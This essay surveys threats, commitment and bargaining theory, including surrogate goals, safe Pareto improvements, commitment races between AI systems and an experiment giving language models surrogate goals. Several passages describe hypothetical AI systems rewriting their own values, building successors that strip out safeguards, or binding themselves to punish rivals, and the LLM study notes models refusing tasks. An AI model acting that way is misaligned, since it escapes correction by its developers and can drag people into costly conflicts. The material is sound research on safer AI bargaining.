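An argument the economist Jack Hirshleifer made in 1987 may explain why people come to dislike being exploited so much that they refuse money. He argued that emotions can guarantee threats and promises that a calculating person wouldn't carry out. Anger makes people retaliate even when it no longer benefits them, and affection or gratitude makes them return favours when nobody could force them to. Frank makes the same point about honesty in his account of blushing. If others can see that a person has these emotions, they will treat that person with more care.

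On this view, natural selection could favour anger because it changes how others behave beforehand, even though acting on it leaves the person worse off. Refusing in private is then a side effect, because someone whose anger protects them in most dealings may also feel it and act on it when nobody is looking.

This doesn't settle whether anger changes what people want or how they choose. Frank described tastes that make an act attractive despite a material loss, which would be changed preferences. Yamagishi and colleagues described people disregarding consequences, which sounds more like a rule that stops them from weighing their options. Anger may well change both what a person wants and how they choose.

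Emotions can also work as commitments without making people reject offers in the private impunity game. A visible desire for revenge would discourage proposers from making low offers in the ultimatum game, but would give a responder no reason to refuse when refusing couldn't hurt the proposer. The Utrecht result counts against the idea that anger makes people ignore consequences, but it is compatible with Hirshleifer's broader point. Schwarz likewise thinks that situations resembling blackmail were common in human evolution, and that selection could have dealt with them by changing what people care about.

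### When selection favours a changed preference

Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel examined this possibility mathematically in *What to maximize if you must* (2007). Like Dekel and colleagues, they separate the payoffs that determine who prospers from the preferences that players act on. They show that selection doesn't eliminate preferences that distort those payoffs, because in almost every game, and for almost every type of distortion, some degree of it benefits the player by changing how opponents play.

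A model discussed by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, shows how this works. Two players each choose a number, a₁ and a₂, and the first receives

u₁ = a₁(m + κa₂ − a₁)

with the same formula, reversed, for the second. If κ is negative, each player's activity harms the other. With m = 10 and κ = −1, the players could be two firms selling in the same market, where everything that either sells lowers the price for both. A player may also care about the other's payoff and maximise u₁ + αu₂. A positive α is altruism and a negative one is spite.

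Two selfish firms each sell 3.33 and earn 11.1. If one becomes visibly spiteful, with α = −1/3, it is willing to sell more because this hurts its rival. The rival sees this and cuts back to 3, earning 9, while the spiteful firm sells 4 and earns 12. Spite spreads because it is profitable, but once both firms are spiteful, each earns only 9.4, less than when both were selfish. If κ is positive, so that the players' activities help each other, selection favours altruism instead, and both end up better off than selfish players would. In either case, the stable value of α is κ/(2 − κ).

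All of this depends on the other side noticing. A rival that couldn't see the spite would go on selling 3.33, and the spiteful firm would earn 10.8, less than if it were selfish. But Heifetz and colleagues found that payoff maximisers need not prevail even when players observe each other's preferences imperfectly. The example suggests why, since a firm with much milder spite (α = −1/20) gains about 0.18 if its rival notices and loses less than 0.01 if it doesn't. Such spite is worth having even if the rival seldom notices.

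A mild dislike of giving in doesn't help the blackmail target in the same way, because the target gains nothing until k passes 90. At that strength, it costs the target 90 if a threatener fails to see the dislike. Selection can build up the dislike gradually only if threats vary enough that a small dislike deters some of them.

DiGiovanni and colleagues object that models of this kind let agents have any degree of altruism or spite but leave out an important competitor, the agent that commits itself to a fixed act whatever the other player is like. When the models include such agents, altruistic or spiteful preferences are no longer the only stable result. If thinking uses up resources, an agent that follows a fixed rule does better in any single game than one that works out how to satisfy its preferences.

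Preferences regain their advantage over fixed rules when agents play many different games, because a single preference can guide an agent through all of them, whereas it would need a separate rule for each. In numerical experiments, DiGiovanni and colleagues found that altruism and spite evolved again if each additional rule carried a large enough penalty. They assumed that players know each other's preferences, and acknowledge that this is a substantial assumption because players often have reason to disguise them.

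This could explain why people have a general dislike of being exploited instead of a separate rule for every kind of bad bargain. But the comparison leaves out an agent that works out the best policy, which also uses one procedure in many games. Whether selection would favour that agent over one with a useful dislike would depend on which needed fewer resources to run and which opponents could recognise more easily.

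## Surrogate goals: changing what is threatened

Both kinds of refuser suffer the full harm whenever a threatener misjudges them and carries out its threat. An agent can try to make such mistakes harmless by adopting a *surrogate goal*, a new goal that it hopes threateners will target instead of what it originally cared about. It gives in as often as before, but if it refuses and the threatener follows through, it loses nothing it originally valued.

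Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems, proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. The name comes from Tobias Baumann's 2017 blog post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

### The platinum sphere

In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. She changes her utility function from U to U′ = U + V, where V gives a very low value to the existence of a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. Bob now threatens to make the sphere. Alice may still pay him because she now finds the sphere horrifying, but if she doesn't, he makes the sphere instead of killing her.

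A surrogate goal doesn't help a target that always pays, because nobody carries out threats against it. Suppose instead that the target in the blackmail case refuses one threat in five, perhaps because it wrongly suspects a bluff. The threatener loses 5 by carrying out a threat against either goal. These are the average results of a threat.

| | Threat against the original goal | Threat against the surrogate goal |
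|---|---|---|
| Target, by its original utility function | −28 | −8 |
| Target, by its new utility function | −28 | −28 |
| Threatener | +7 | +7 |

The −28 is 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−100). With the surrogate goal, the second term disappears from the top row, because the target didn't originally mind the sphere. The target still loses 8 on average to extortion, and Baumann doesn't claim to have solved that.

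The threatener does equally well in both columns, so the target has to give it a small reason to prefer the surrogate. For example, if making the sphere reduced the threatener's payoff by 4 instead of 5, it would get 7.2 by threatening to make the sphere. If the target refused outright, the threatener would get nothing.

### What a surrogate goal has to be like

A surrogate goal shouldn't interfere with the agent's other goals. Platinum spheres of exactly that size practically never occur, so Alice can normally ignore them. She could also make the goal dormant, so that she minds a sphere only if someone makes it to carry out a threat. But she would then need a reliable way to recognise threats, and Baumann thinks they are quite difficult to distinguish from ordinary trade.

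Threats against the surrogate goal should also be hard to combine with threats against the original goal. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a death threat would attack both goals at once. Even with the sphere, Bob might threaten both to make it and to kill her, so that she has as much as possible to lose. Baumann suggests making the sphere worse for Alice the larger it is, without limit. A threatener who wanted a bigger threat could then threaten a bigger sphere instead of also threatening her life.

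Bob must also believe that Alice cares about the sphere. If she really changes but he thinks it is a trick, he will threaten her life as before, and she will respond as before, since she still wants to live. She is then no worse off than if she hadn't changed. But once she has changed, she has a strong reason to keep quiet about it, because anyone who learns that she dreads platinum spheres can threaten her with one. So it is easier for her to announce the change before she makes it.

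In a 2018 follow-up post, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann points out that credibility conflicts with non-interference. People usually learn what others value by watching what they do. Alice looks both ways before crossing the road, which shows that she wants to live, but a well-designed surrogate goal never leads her to do anything about platinum spheres. She could prove that she cares by spending some money to prevent them, but this would waste resources. Baumann hopes that designers could avoid the conflict by building AI systems whose goals anyone can inspect.

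Finally, the change should leave threats about as attractive as they were. If it makes them more attractive, Alice will face more extortion. If it makes them less attractive, threateners may punish her to discourage such changes. They would target her original goal, since that is all she cares about when deciding whether to change. Baumann calls a change that avoids both problems *threatener-neutral*. This is hard to achieve, because a fall in the price of platinum could make the sphere a much cheaper threat than murder.

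Threateners also know things that the target doesn't, such as how much trouble a particular threat would cause them. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models this with two numbers: θ_O is the threatener's payoff from carrying out a threat against the original goal, and θ_S is its payoff from carrying out one against the surrogate. The threatener chooses the surrogate if θ_S is greater than θ_O. If T is the original harm and p is the probability that the threatener carries out its threat, the surrogate goal improves the target's expected result by

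p · T · P(θ_S > θ_O)

But a threatener that finds its threat easier to carry out can also demand more. Baumann estimates the target's expected loss from this as

α · E[max(θ_S − θ_O, 0)] / 2

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how credible the threat is. In his example, both payoffs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the average for the surrogate is higher by μ. If μ is 0, threateners choose the surrogate only half the time, and the target's bargaining loss is about 0.28α. If μ is 2, they choose it 92 per cent of the time, but the loss rises to about 1.03α. The target can't have both a very small loss and a high chance of deflecting the threat. Accepting the larger loss makes most sense when T is very large, which is the kind of threat that Baumann is most concerned about.

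If Alice's relatives also want her to live, and each of them adopts a different surrogate goal, a threatener may prefer to threaten her life, because that puts pressure on the whole family at once.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer later generalized the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). A change is a *Pareto improvement* if it leaves nobody worse off and, usually, somebody better off. Oesterheld and Conitzer look for changes that are certain to be Pareto improvements even if nobody can predict what would have happened otherwise.

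Their example involves two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, which both want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, which can demand the desert or let the other country have it. A country with an army can invade one without an army, so each commission is better off raising an army whatever the other does. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

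The parliaments could instead tell their commissions not to raise armies and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. They might do this by paying the commissions according to the middle column of the table. The payoffs, given as (Aliceland, Bobbesia), are from the full draft of December 2021.

| Who demands the desert | Original game, with armies | What the commissions are told to value, without armies | What the countries really get, without armies |
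|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. If the demands clash, each country gets 1 instead of −3, and if they don't, each gets the same as before.

Let Γ be the original game, Γˢ the new one, and Π(Γ) whatever outcome the commissions would reach in Γ. The new game is a *safe Pareto improvement* if

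u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ))

for every country with certainty, where u is the countries' original utility function. Oesterheld and Conitzer need two assumptions to show this. One is that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't affect their play. The other is that they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs.

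The parliaments don't need to know how likely war is, because the new game can't leave either country worse off. The size of the gain depends on how often the commissions demand the desert. If each demanded it a quarter of the time, which is the game's symmetric equilibrium, war would break out one time in sixteen. Each country would get 0.75 on average in the original game and 1 in the new one.

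The commissions are told to value a harmless clash at −3, rather than its true worth of 1, to preserve each side's bargaining position. If they used the true value, each would do better to demand the desert whatever the other did, so both would demand it and get 1. A country that would have won the desert (worth 2) without the agreement would then be worse off. Each parliament also has to make its instructions conditional on the other's, or one country could keep its army and invade.

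Sometimes one side can make a safe Pareto improvement alone, as Alice tries to do. In the 2022 journal version, Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that a player who alone can make commitments should still care whether the other side ends up worse off, because the other side may retaliate against a commitment that gives it an unfair result. They mention the ultimatum game, where people refuse money for much the same reason.

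### Improvements without new utilities

Oesterheld and Conitzer's parliaments don't assign probabilities to what their commissions will do. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask whether agents that do assign such probabilities, and maximise expected utility, would choose safe Pareto improvements for themselves.

They imagine two people who have AI assistants schedule a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, Slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and Slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree on a slot, both people get 0. Each assistant is a program that can read the other's code. If each person expects the other's program to yield, each will submit a program that insists on their own favourite slot, and the meeting won't happen.

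DiGiovanni and colleagues add a *renegotiation program*, which works like this:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its default plan.
2. It works out what would happen if both programs followed their default plans.
3. If the two programs propose the same improvement on that result, it carries out the improvement. Otherwise, it follows its default plan.

Both programs could, for example, propose Slot 3 whenever their default plans clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding renegotiation to a default plan never lowers a player's expected payoff, provided the player is certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

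But the players might propose different improvements, which would leave them with the same problem as before. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of results it would accept, which can depend on the other program. The programs then choose from the results that both accept. Under similar assumptions, each player is willing to accept enough results to guarantee both players at least their own lowest payoff from any *efficient* outcome, one where nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. In the scheduling example, that minimum is 1 for each player. Offering the second person Slot 3 after a clash gives them no reason to hold out, because they could have got the same payoff by accepting Slot 1.

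In a 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk points out several assumptions that need more work, including that the players commit independently and that each can check exactly how the other's program would have responded to a different program. One of the algorithms also makes its fallback offer unconditionally, which could encourage the other side to bargain harder.

The scheduling example doesn't require anyone to value Slot 3 differently. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, also leave the players' utilities unchanged. Their players first commit to real actions and payments that depend on the result of a *token game*. They then play that game, whose moves have no effect in themselves. In one example, two players who both "dare" would each get −9 in the original game. In the token game, the same choices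 commit them to a lottery between that outcome and a peaceful one, and the lottery is worth −2 to each. If only the first player dares, the second makes a concession that gives the first player 8, and the first player pays back 3. The result is (5, 3), compared with (5, 1) in the original game.

The token game works because every payoff v in the original game becomes 0.5v + 2.5. This keeps the players' strategic position the same but improves every result. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing such payments made safe Pareto improvements considerably more common and larger.

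### Has the agent's utility function changed?

Baumann describes Alice as changing her utility function, but he says that an agent using updateless decision theory, which chooses a whole policy in advance, wouldn't need to. If the best policy by U is to treat threats to make the sphere as seriously as a U′ maximiser would, the agent follows that policy without ever caring about the sphere itself. In the blackmail figures, responding to these threats as it would to real ones is worth −8 to the agent, while ignoring them and receiving real threats is worth −28.

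This reverses the roles in the blackmail case. The act-by-act chooser with its original utilities ignores the threat because the sphere is harmless, while the policy chooser sometimes gives up 10 to prevent something that would not harm it. MacIntosh's complaint about acting against one's preferences applies to this choice too.

The Center on Long-Term Risk draws the same distinction in its agenda. It calls a policy *concession-equivalent* if, for any demand, the target is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal, when carrying out either would be about equally bad for the threatener. It uses "surrogate goal" only for a change of preference, where the agent comes to dislike the surrogate outcome for its own sake. Either can deflect threats, so an agent doesn't need to change its preferences to do so.

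The two should behave differently when nobody is making a threat. If a sphere were about to form by accident in a refinery, an agent that disliked spheres for their own sake would spend resources to stop it, and one with a concession-equivalent policy wouldn't. This resembles the test with the mistaken bank payment. The difference would be hard to see if the surrogate goal were dormant.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's desert example, only the commissions' utilities change, while the parliaments still value peace and oil as before. The economist Amartya Sen and the sociologist Werner Raub had used changed preferences differently. They proposed that two prisoners could each come to prefer cooperating if the other cooperates, which would allow them to trust each other. That change in preferences is itself the commitment, much as pride is in the blackmail case. The two countries instead commit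 themselves by publicly binding the commissions, and the commissions' new utilities only keep the bargaining the same.

But a new preference may be easier for others to check than a policy. The agenda raises the possibility that an agent could show a threatener its surrogate goal without proving how it would have behaved in situations that never arose. If so, an agent that can choose by policy might still want the new preference, just as it might want visible pride.

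An agent that can choose any policy might also prefer not to use a surrogate. Losing 8 is better than losing 28, but a target known to refuse may lose nothing. Oesterheld points out that showing a safe Pareto improvement is better than the default doesn't show that it is better than every other departure from the default. Baumann would answer that threateners may punish a target for refusing but have no reason to punish it for adopting a neutral surrogate. He also suggests adopting the surrogate first, so that any punishment for later refusals falls on the surrogate.

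### Would the agent change itself again?

In the same year as Baumann's post, Yudkowsky (2017) considered and rejected a similar idea in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. He worried that if an AI system accurately represented everything humans value, an error that reversed its utility function would make it pursue whatever humans consider worst. As a safeguard, a designer might program the system to treat the appearance of a particular string of characters on a piece of paper as the worst possible event. If its utility function were then reversed, the system would fill the universe with such pieces of paper, which would be no worse for us than other ways of destroying everything. Extortionists would also threaten the system by saying they would produce the paper.

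Yudkowsky objects that the system would want to remove the safeguard. It would realise that people would write the string only because its utility function singles it out, and that they would have no reason to write it if the system built a successor that didn't mind it. Because its present utility function treats the string as a catastrophe, the system would strongly favour building that successor.

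Baumann accepts that Alice might want to remove her surrogate goal, and adds that she might want to replace it. Suppose she considers adopting a second surrogate goal, about a gold cube. Under her present utility function, she loses 28 on average from threats against the sphere, but would lose only 8 from threats against the cube. So she adopts the cube goal for the same reason she adopted the sphere goal.

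Replacing the sphere needn't harm Alice's original goals, as long as threats move on to the cube. But if she keeps changing her values, threateners may stop believing her and go back to threatening her life. Removing the sphere without replacing it would also send the threats back to her life. But she has less reason to do this than Yudkowsky's system does. The string on the paper is worse than anything else that could happen to his system, so removing it makes the worst threat smaller. If Alice considers the sphere and her death equally bad, removing the sphere leaves her average loss at 28 by her present utility function. She would gain only to the extent that she minds the sphere more than death or that the sphere attracts more threats.

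Baumann replies that Alice could commit herself not to change again, for instance by caring about keeping her new utility function for its own sake. He says this may be a satisfactory solution, but admits that it isn't clear how to make such a commitment. Forbidding all future changes would also rule out any that turned out to be useful for other reasons. A similar ban could even prevent an agent from adopting a surrogate goal in the first place. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. The system then couldn't adopt a surrogate goal if no humans were left to ask.

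As a different repair, Yudkowsky suggests choosing an event that would probably happen at least once anyway, and making the system care just enough to put a little effort into preventing it. The system would then have a reason to keep the goal, since a successor without it would let the event happen. Baumann instead wanted a sphere so rare that Alice never has to do anything about it. But regular small efforts at prevention would also help convince threateners that the goal was real, so the small waste might be worthwhile for both reasons. Yudkowsky preferred to avoid the problem by not giving early AI systems a full representation of human values.

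The objection doesn't affect an agent that only follows a concession-equivalent policy. Such an agent never dislikes the sphere, so it has no dislike to replace or remove. By its original utility function, the policy is still worth −8 and the alternative −28. Changing the agent's preferences requires a way to keep the new preference in place, while changing how it chooses requires an agent that will keep making concessions to prevent harmless things.

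### Refusing more because refusing is cheap

A target who knows that the sphere is harmless will be tempted to refuse more often. Suppose the target starts to refuse half of all threats against the surrogate. If the threatener kept making them, the target would lose only 5 on average by its original utility function, instead of 8. But the threatener would now get only 2.5 on average from threatening the surrogate, compared with 7 from threatening the original goal, where the target still pays four times out of five. The threatener would go back to threatening the original goal, and the target would again lose 28.

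The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes two conditions to exclude this. *Participation independence* means an agent makes the same demands as it would if the other side hadn't taken part in the improvement. *Foreknowledge independence* means it makes the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent that demands 60 per cent of a disputed resource whether or not the other side takes part satisfies the first condition. It violates the second if it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. Which condition agents need is still an open question.

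The order of events may also matter. If Alice adopts the surrogate goal first, she will already dread the sphere when she decides how firmly to bargain. If she decides beforehand, knowing that she will soon be safe, she has an incentive to bargain too aggressively. Anyone who gives a surrogate goal to a delegate but still makes some decisions personally, such as how tough a delegate to send, has the same incentive.

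### An experiment with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could respond the same way to both kinds of threat. The surrogate goal was to prevent a threatener from burning their own money. They used November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Claude 3 Opus from 2024, all much weaker than current models.

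The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys an advertisement. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version contains a pointless threat, which the model should ignore. The researchers sampled each model's answers repeatedly to estimate how often the model gave in, and compared its response to the surrogate threat with its original response to the ordinary one.

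They first had to adjust the models' normal behaviour. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the task trivial, while others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. The researchers added instructions and examples to make the responses more varied and sensible.

They then compared three main methods:

- **Prompting.** The model receives an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt one.
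- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers train the model further on examples that pair surrogate threats with responses suited to ordinary threats. They did this only with GPT-3.5, in April 2024, using 69 scenarios for training and the other 32 for testing.
- **A three-step procedure.** The model first decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model rewrites it as an ordinary threat. Then, in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals, the model responds to the rewritten version.

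The fresh conversation removes a reason for the model to refuse more often. If the conversation revealed that the threat was only against a surrogate, the model might give in less readily, since refusing couldn't really hurt the user.

Fine-tuning matched the intended responses best, the three-step procedure did almost as well, and prompting did much worse. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own responses worked better than fine-tuning it on responses from the more capable GPT-4.

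The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was threatening to burn it, such as a bush fire approaching a house with cash inside. Ideally, the surrogate goal would make no difference here. The three-step procedure shifted the models' probability of acting to save the money by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Prompting shifted it by slightly more than 5 points when the models reasoned before answering, and by more than 10 when they didn't. For fine-tuned models that also received the simple prompt, the shift was about 9 points, part of which may be due to the prompt. These figures are square roots of average squared differences, so they give the rough size of the shift but not its direction.

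Fine-tuning can be compared to a changed goal and the three-step procedure to a changed way of choosing, though this is an interpretation that Oesterheld and colleagues don't propose. It fits the three-step procedure fairly well, since the model that makes the final decision is unchanged and isn't told that anyone threatened to burn money. The first step also works like the trigger of a dormant goal. The comparison is weaker for fine-tuning. The larger shift outside threats would be expected if the model had come to care about burning money, but training on responses could also cause it by making the model's behaviour less precise. As with the refuser, the responses alone don't show which explanation is correct.

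The scenarios had clear surrogate versions and allowed only two responses, giving in or not. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a real target might have other options, such as running advertisements to counter the rumours, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be. The experiment also had no threatener taking part. The researchers suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

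## Threateners who commit themselves too

An adversary can use the same methods that a target uses to become a refuser. The threatener in the blackmail case has bound itself to do the harm if the target refuses, but it still looks at the target before deciding whether to make a threat. If it instead binds itself to threaten everyone, or comes to enjoy threatening people whether or not they pay, a target's reputation for refusing will no longer deter it.

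Suppose each side fixes its policy once and for all. The payoffs are given as (target, threatener).

| | Threatener threatens nobody | Threatener threatens everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Target's policy is to pay | 0, 0 | −10, +10 |
| Target's policy is to refuse | 0, 0 | −100, −5 |

If the target fixes its policy first and the threatener sees it, the target can refuse and both get 0. If the threatener goes first and the target sees this, the target does better by paying. If neither can see the other's policy, a target that refuses may meet a threatener that threatens everyone, which is the worst result for both.

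The target depends more on being seen than the threatener does. A threatener that can't see the target still expects to gain from a threat if it thinks the chance of refusal is below two thirds. Refusing helps the target only by changing what the threatener does, so the target does better to pay a threatener that has stopped looking, as with any indiscriminate threatener. This gives a threatener a reason to stop looking and to let targets know that it has.

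Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* is concerned with threats that people don't automatically believe, because the threats commit a country to something it might prefer not to do. Such threats are easier to believe when they come from someone who seems beyond persuasion. In one of Schelling's examples, a man threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10, and he is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

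### Racing to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes what may happen when both sides understand the advantage of going first. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. When two such agents play Chicken, a game where two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other will then swerve.

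"First" here refers to the order of reasoning. An agent that works out what another has committed itself to before making its own choice comes second, even if it acts earlier in the day. Thinking carefully about an opponent is therefore risky, and each agent is under pressure to commit itself while it still knows very little. Kokotajlo has a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He asks us to imagine what would have happened if she had been able to bind herself to do it.

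Agents that only want to protect themselves can get caught in the race too. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems each modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose one side can take any amount x up to 10, leaving the other with 20 − 2x or 10, whichever is less. The Nash solution gives them 5 and 10, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them 6.67 each. If each side has committed to the solution that favours it, they go to war.

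An obvious objection is that clever agents would foresee this and make wiser commitments. Kokotajlo replies that although they would all benefit from learning more before they commit themselves, each gains by committing before the others do. He adds that people can hardly ever make a lifelong commitment, but a machine could make one by altering its code. He isn't certain that the problem is big.

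### Why refusing does not settle who moves first

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that choosing by policy doesn't solve the problem of the race to commit first when both sides do it. An agent that chooses this way can act at any time as it would have committed itself to act, so it may seem to have no need to commit early. But when both agents do this, each ignores what it has learned about the other's demands, because taking them into account would weaken its position. They are then back to playing Chicken without seeing each other, and each stands firm to the extent that it originally expected the other to yield.

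Those expectations need not match. A threatener might start out believing that 60 per cent of targets refuse. Threatening everyone then has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1, so it threatens everyone. A target might start out believing that nearly all threateners check first, and so become a refuser. If these two meet, the target loses 100 and the threatener loses 5, although each chose the best policy given its beliefs.

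DiGiovanni thinks people often overlook this because they assume the other side will respond to a firm policy in whatever way is best for itself. But the refuser didn't choose its policy as the best response to the threatener's, since that would have left it open to exploitation. The threatener may have reasoned the same way. DiGiovanni still expects capable agents to avoid the worst conflicts on the whole, partly because more agents will accept a fair demand than a greedy one, but he denies that anyone has shown they must avoid them.

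Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to someone who appears committed. But he accepted that there was an underlying problem he didn't know how to solve. Wei Dai, who had been thinking about the problem since 2009, was less sure that a solution existed. He thought the best anyone could do might be to race as cleverly as they could.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from 2025, began as a more optimistic answer (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Its author argued that there is no need to hurry, because an agent can think for as long as it likes if it avoids working out what the other side will do. The author also proposed a way to keep small disagreements small. Two sides are dividing a pie, and each has committed itself to taking 51 per cent. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49 per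 cent, and then half a point more for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. The share x that each ends up with satisfies

x = 49 − 0.5(51 − x)

so x is 47, and only 6 per cent of the pie is lost. If both had demanded 60 per cent, the same kind of rule would have left each with 20. The blackmail case has no such gradation, since the threatener does the full harm of 100 however little the two sides disagree about.

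The author then found a flaw. Suppose you refuse all ultimatums, except from any agent that made itself unable to back down before it could have known about this exception. Yielding to such agents saves you from a fight and doesn't seem to encourage more of them, because they couldn't have been counting on it. But if everyone makes this exception, blindly and irrevocably committing to an ultimatum is a winning move after all.

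A commenter had already given a different reason to expect these races to end fairly: refusing a rock's offer punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. If agents often turn themselves into rocks, people will grow suspicious of all rocks and refuse their offers, so becoming one will no longer be worthwhile. After finding the flaw, the post's author thought this explanation might be the better one, although it had at first seemed impossible that a refusal could influence a much simpler mind that couldn't predict it.

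### An adversary that has come to want the harm

Instead of binding itself, a threatener can change what it wants. In the blackmail case, it loses 5 by doing the harm. Suppose it acquires a taste for harming people, worth 8. The threatener now gains 3 by doing the harm, so it would go ahead even if nobody had any money. It offers to refrain for 10. Under the working definition, this isn't a threat, because the threatener would lose nothing by going ahead. It looks more like a statement of what will happen anyway, with an offer to prevent it.

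If the threatener had always been like this, the target should pay, assuming the threatener keeps its bargains even though it would still enjoy doing the harm after being paid. No policy of the target's could have removed the danger, so losing 10 is better than losing 100.

The answer changes if the threatener acquired a taste for doing harm in order to collect money. Judged by its old preferences, acquiring the taste was worth +10 if targets would pay and −5 if they would refuse. These are the same payoffs as for making an ordinary threat, but they apply to the earlier decision to acquire the taste. A target that pays everyone who enjoys doing harm makes that decision profitable, so refusing removes the incentive. One commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* observed that adversaries have an incentive to make themselves sadistic so that their threats look like offers, but that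 they wouldn't have done so unless they expected the commenter to respond to incentives.

So a policy chooser has to ask where the preference came from, but usually it won't know. Let f be the share of apparent sadists that acquired the taste in order to extract payments and would have been deterred by a refuser. Paying them all is worth −10 per encounter. Refusing removes only the deterrable ones, so it is worth −100(1 − f). Refusing is better only if f is above 0.9.

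Yudkowsky explores the same idea in *Planecrash*, a work of fiction he co-wrote. Its gods won't give in to anyone who threatens to destroy the world to get concessions, but they will bargain with someone who honestly prefers destruction to the way things are. A man who prefers it because so many people in that world go to hell gains the power to destroy it. One of the gods would welcome the bargain but must avoid helping him succeed, because the other gods would then regard the man as a pawn and his demand as that god's own threat.

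A refuser by preference faces a different form of the problem, which depends on what it dislikes. If it hates yielding only to those who would lose by doing the harm, an adversary that has acquired a taste for doing harm will get the 10. If it hates yielding to anyone who threatens harm to get money, it will also refuse the born sadist and lose 100. To avoid both mistakes, its dislike would have to depend on the adversary's history.

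When both sides have changed their preferences, both can prefer a fight. A target with a dislike of 140 prefers the harm to paying, and the threatener with the taste for harm gets 3 from it and nothing from walking away. By their original preferences, this is the worst outcome in the table. A threatener that had only bound itself would still count the harm as a loss of 5, so it would have a reason to look for an arrangement that made the harm unnecessary, such as a surrogate goal. A threatener that enjoys the harm has much less reason to look for one. The revenge term that Omohundro suggested for defence carries the same risk.

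### What counts as a threat

"Refuse all threats" is useful advice only to someone who can recognise a threat. The working definition requires that the threatener would lose by doing the harm. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, also regarded this loss as typical, because it makes threats hard to believe. But the definition doesn't quite match ordinary usage. Another commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* imagined a man who enjoys blowing up cars and wants $10,000 to spare yours. He would gain by blowing up your car, but most people would still call his demand blackmail.

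A rival definition compares the victim's outcomes with a *default*, what would have happened without the demand. *Extortion and trade negotiations* counts a situation as extortion if the victim does worse than the default both by surrendering and by resisting an extorter who then carries out the threat. Walking away from a trade isn't extortion under this definition, because it only returns both sides to the default.

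On another view, a threat is a harm that someone would do only because they expect the other side to respond to it. The imaginary society in *Planecrash* uses the word roughly this way. Its people believe ideal agents never give in to such threats and therefore never make them. Their government imposes only penalties it would have reason to impose even if they deterred no one. Sending killers away isn't a threat, because it protects everyone else regardless. Crucifying people who don't pay their taxes would be a threat, because it achieves nothing unless fear makes others pay.

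The definitions give different results for a mortgage lender, a robber and a nuclear deterrent.

| Announcement | Does carrying it out cost the speaker? | Is the harm worse than the default? | Is it pointless unless the other side responds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay your mortgage or we take the house" | Usually not | Yes, if the default is keeping the house; no, if it is never having had the loan | Usually not |
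| "Your money or I shoot" | Usually | Yes | Usually |
| "Attack us and we will retaliate" | Yes | Yes, if the default is peace | Yes |

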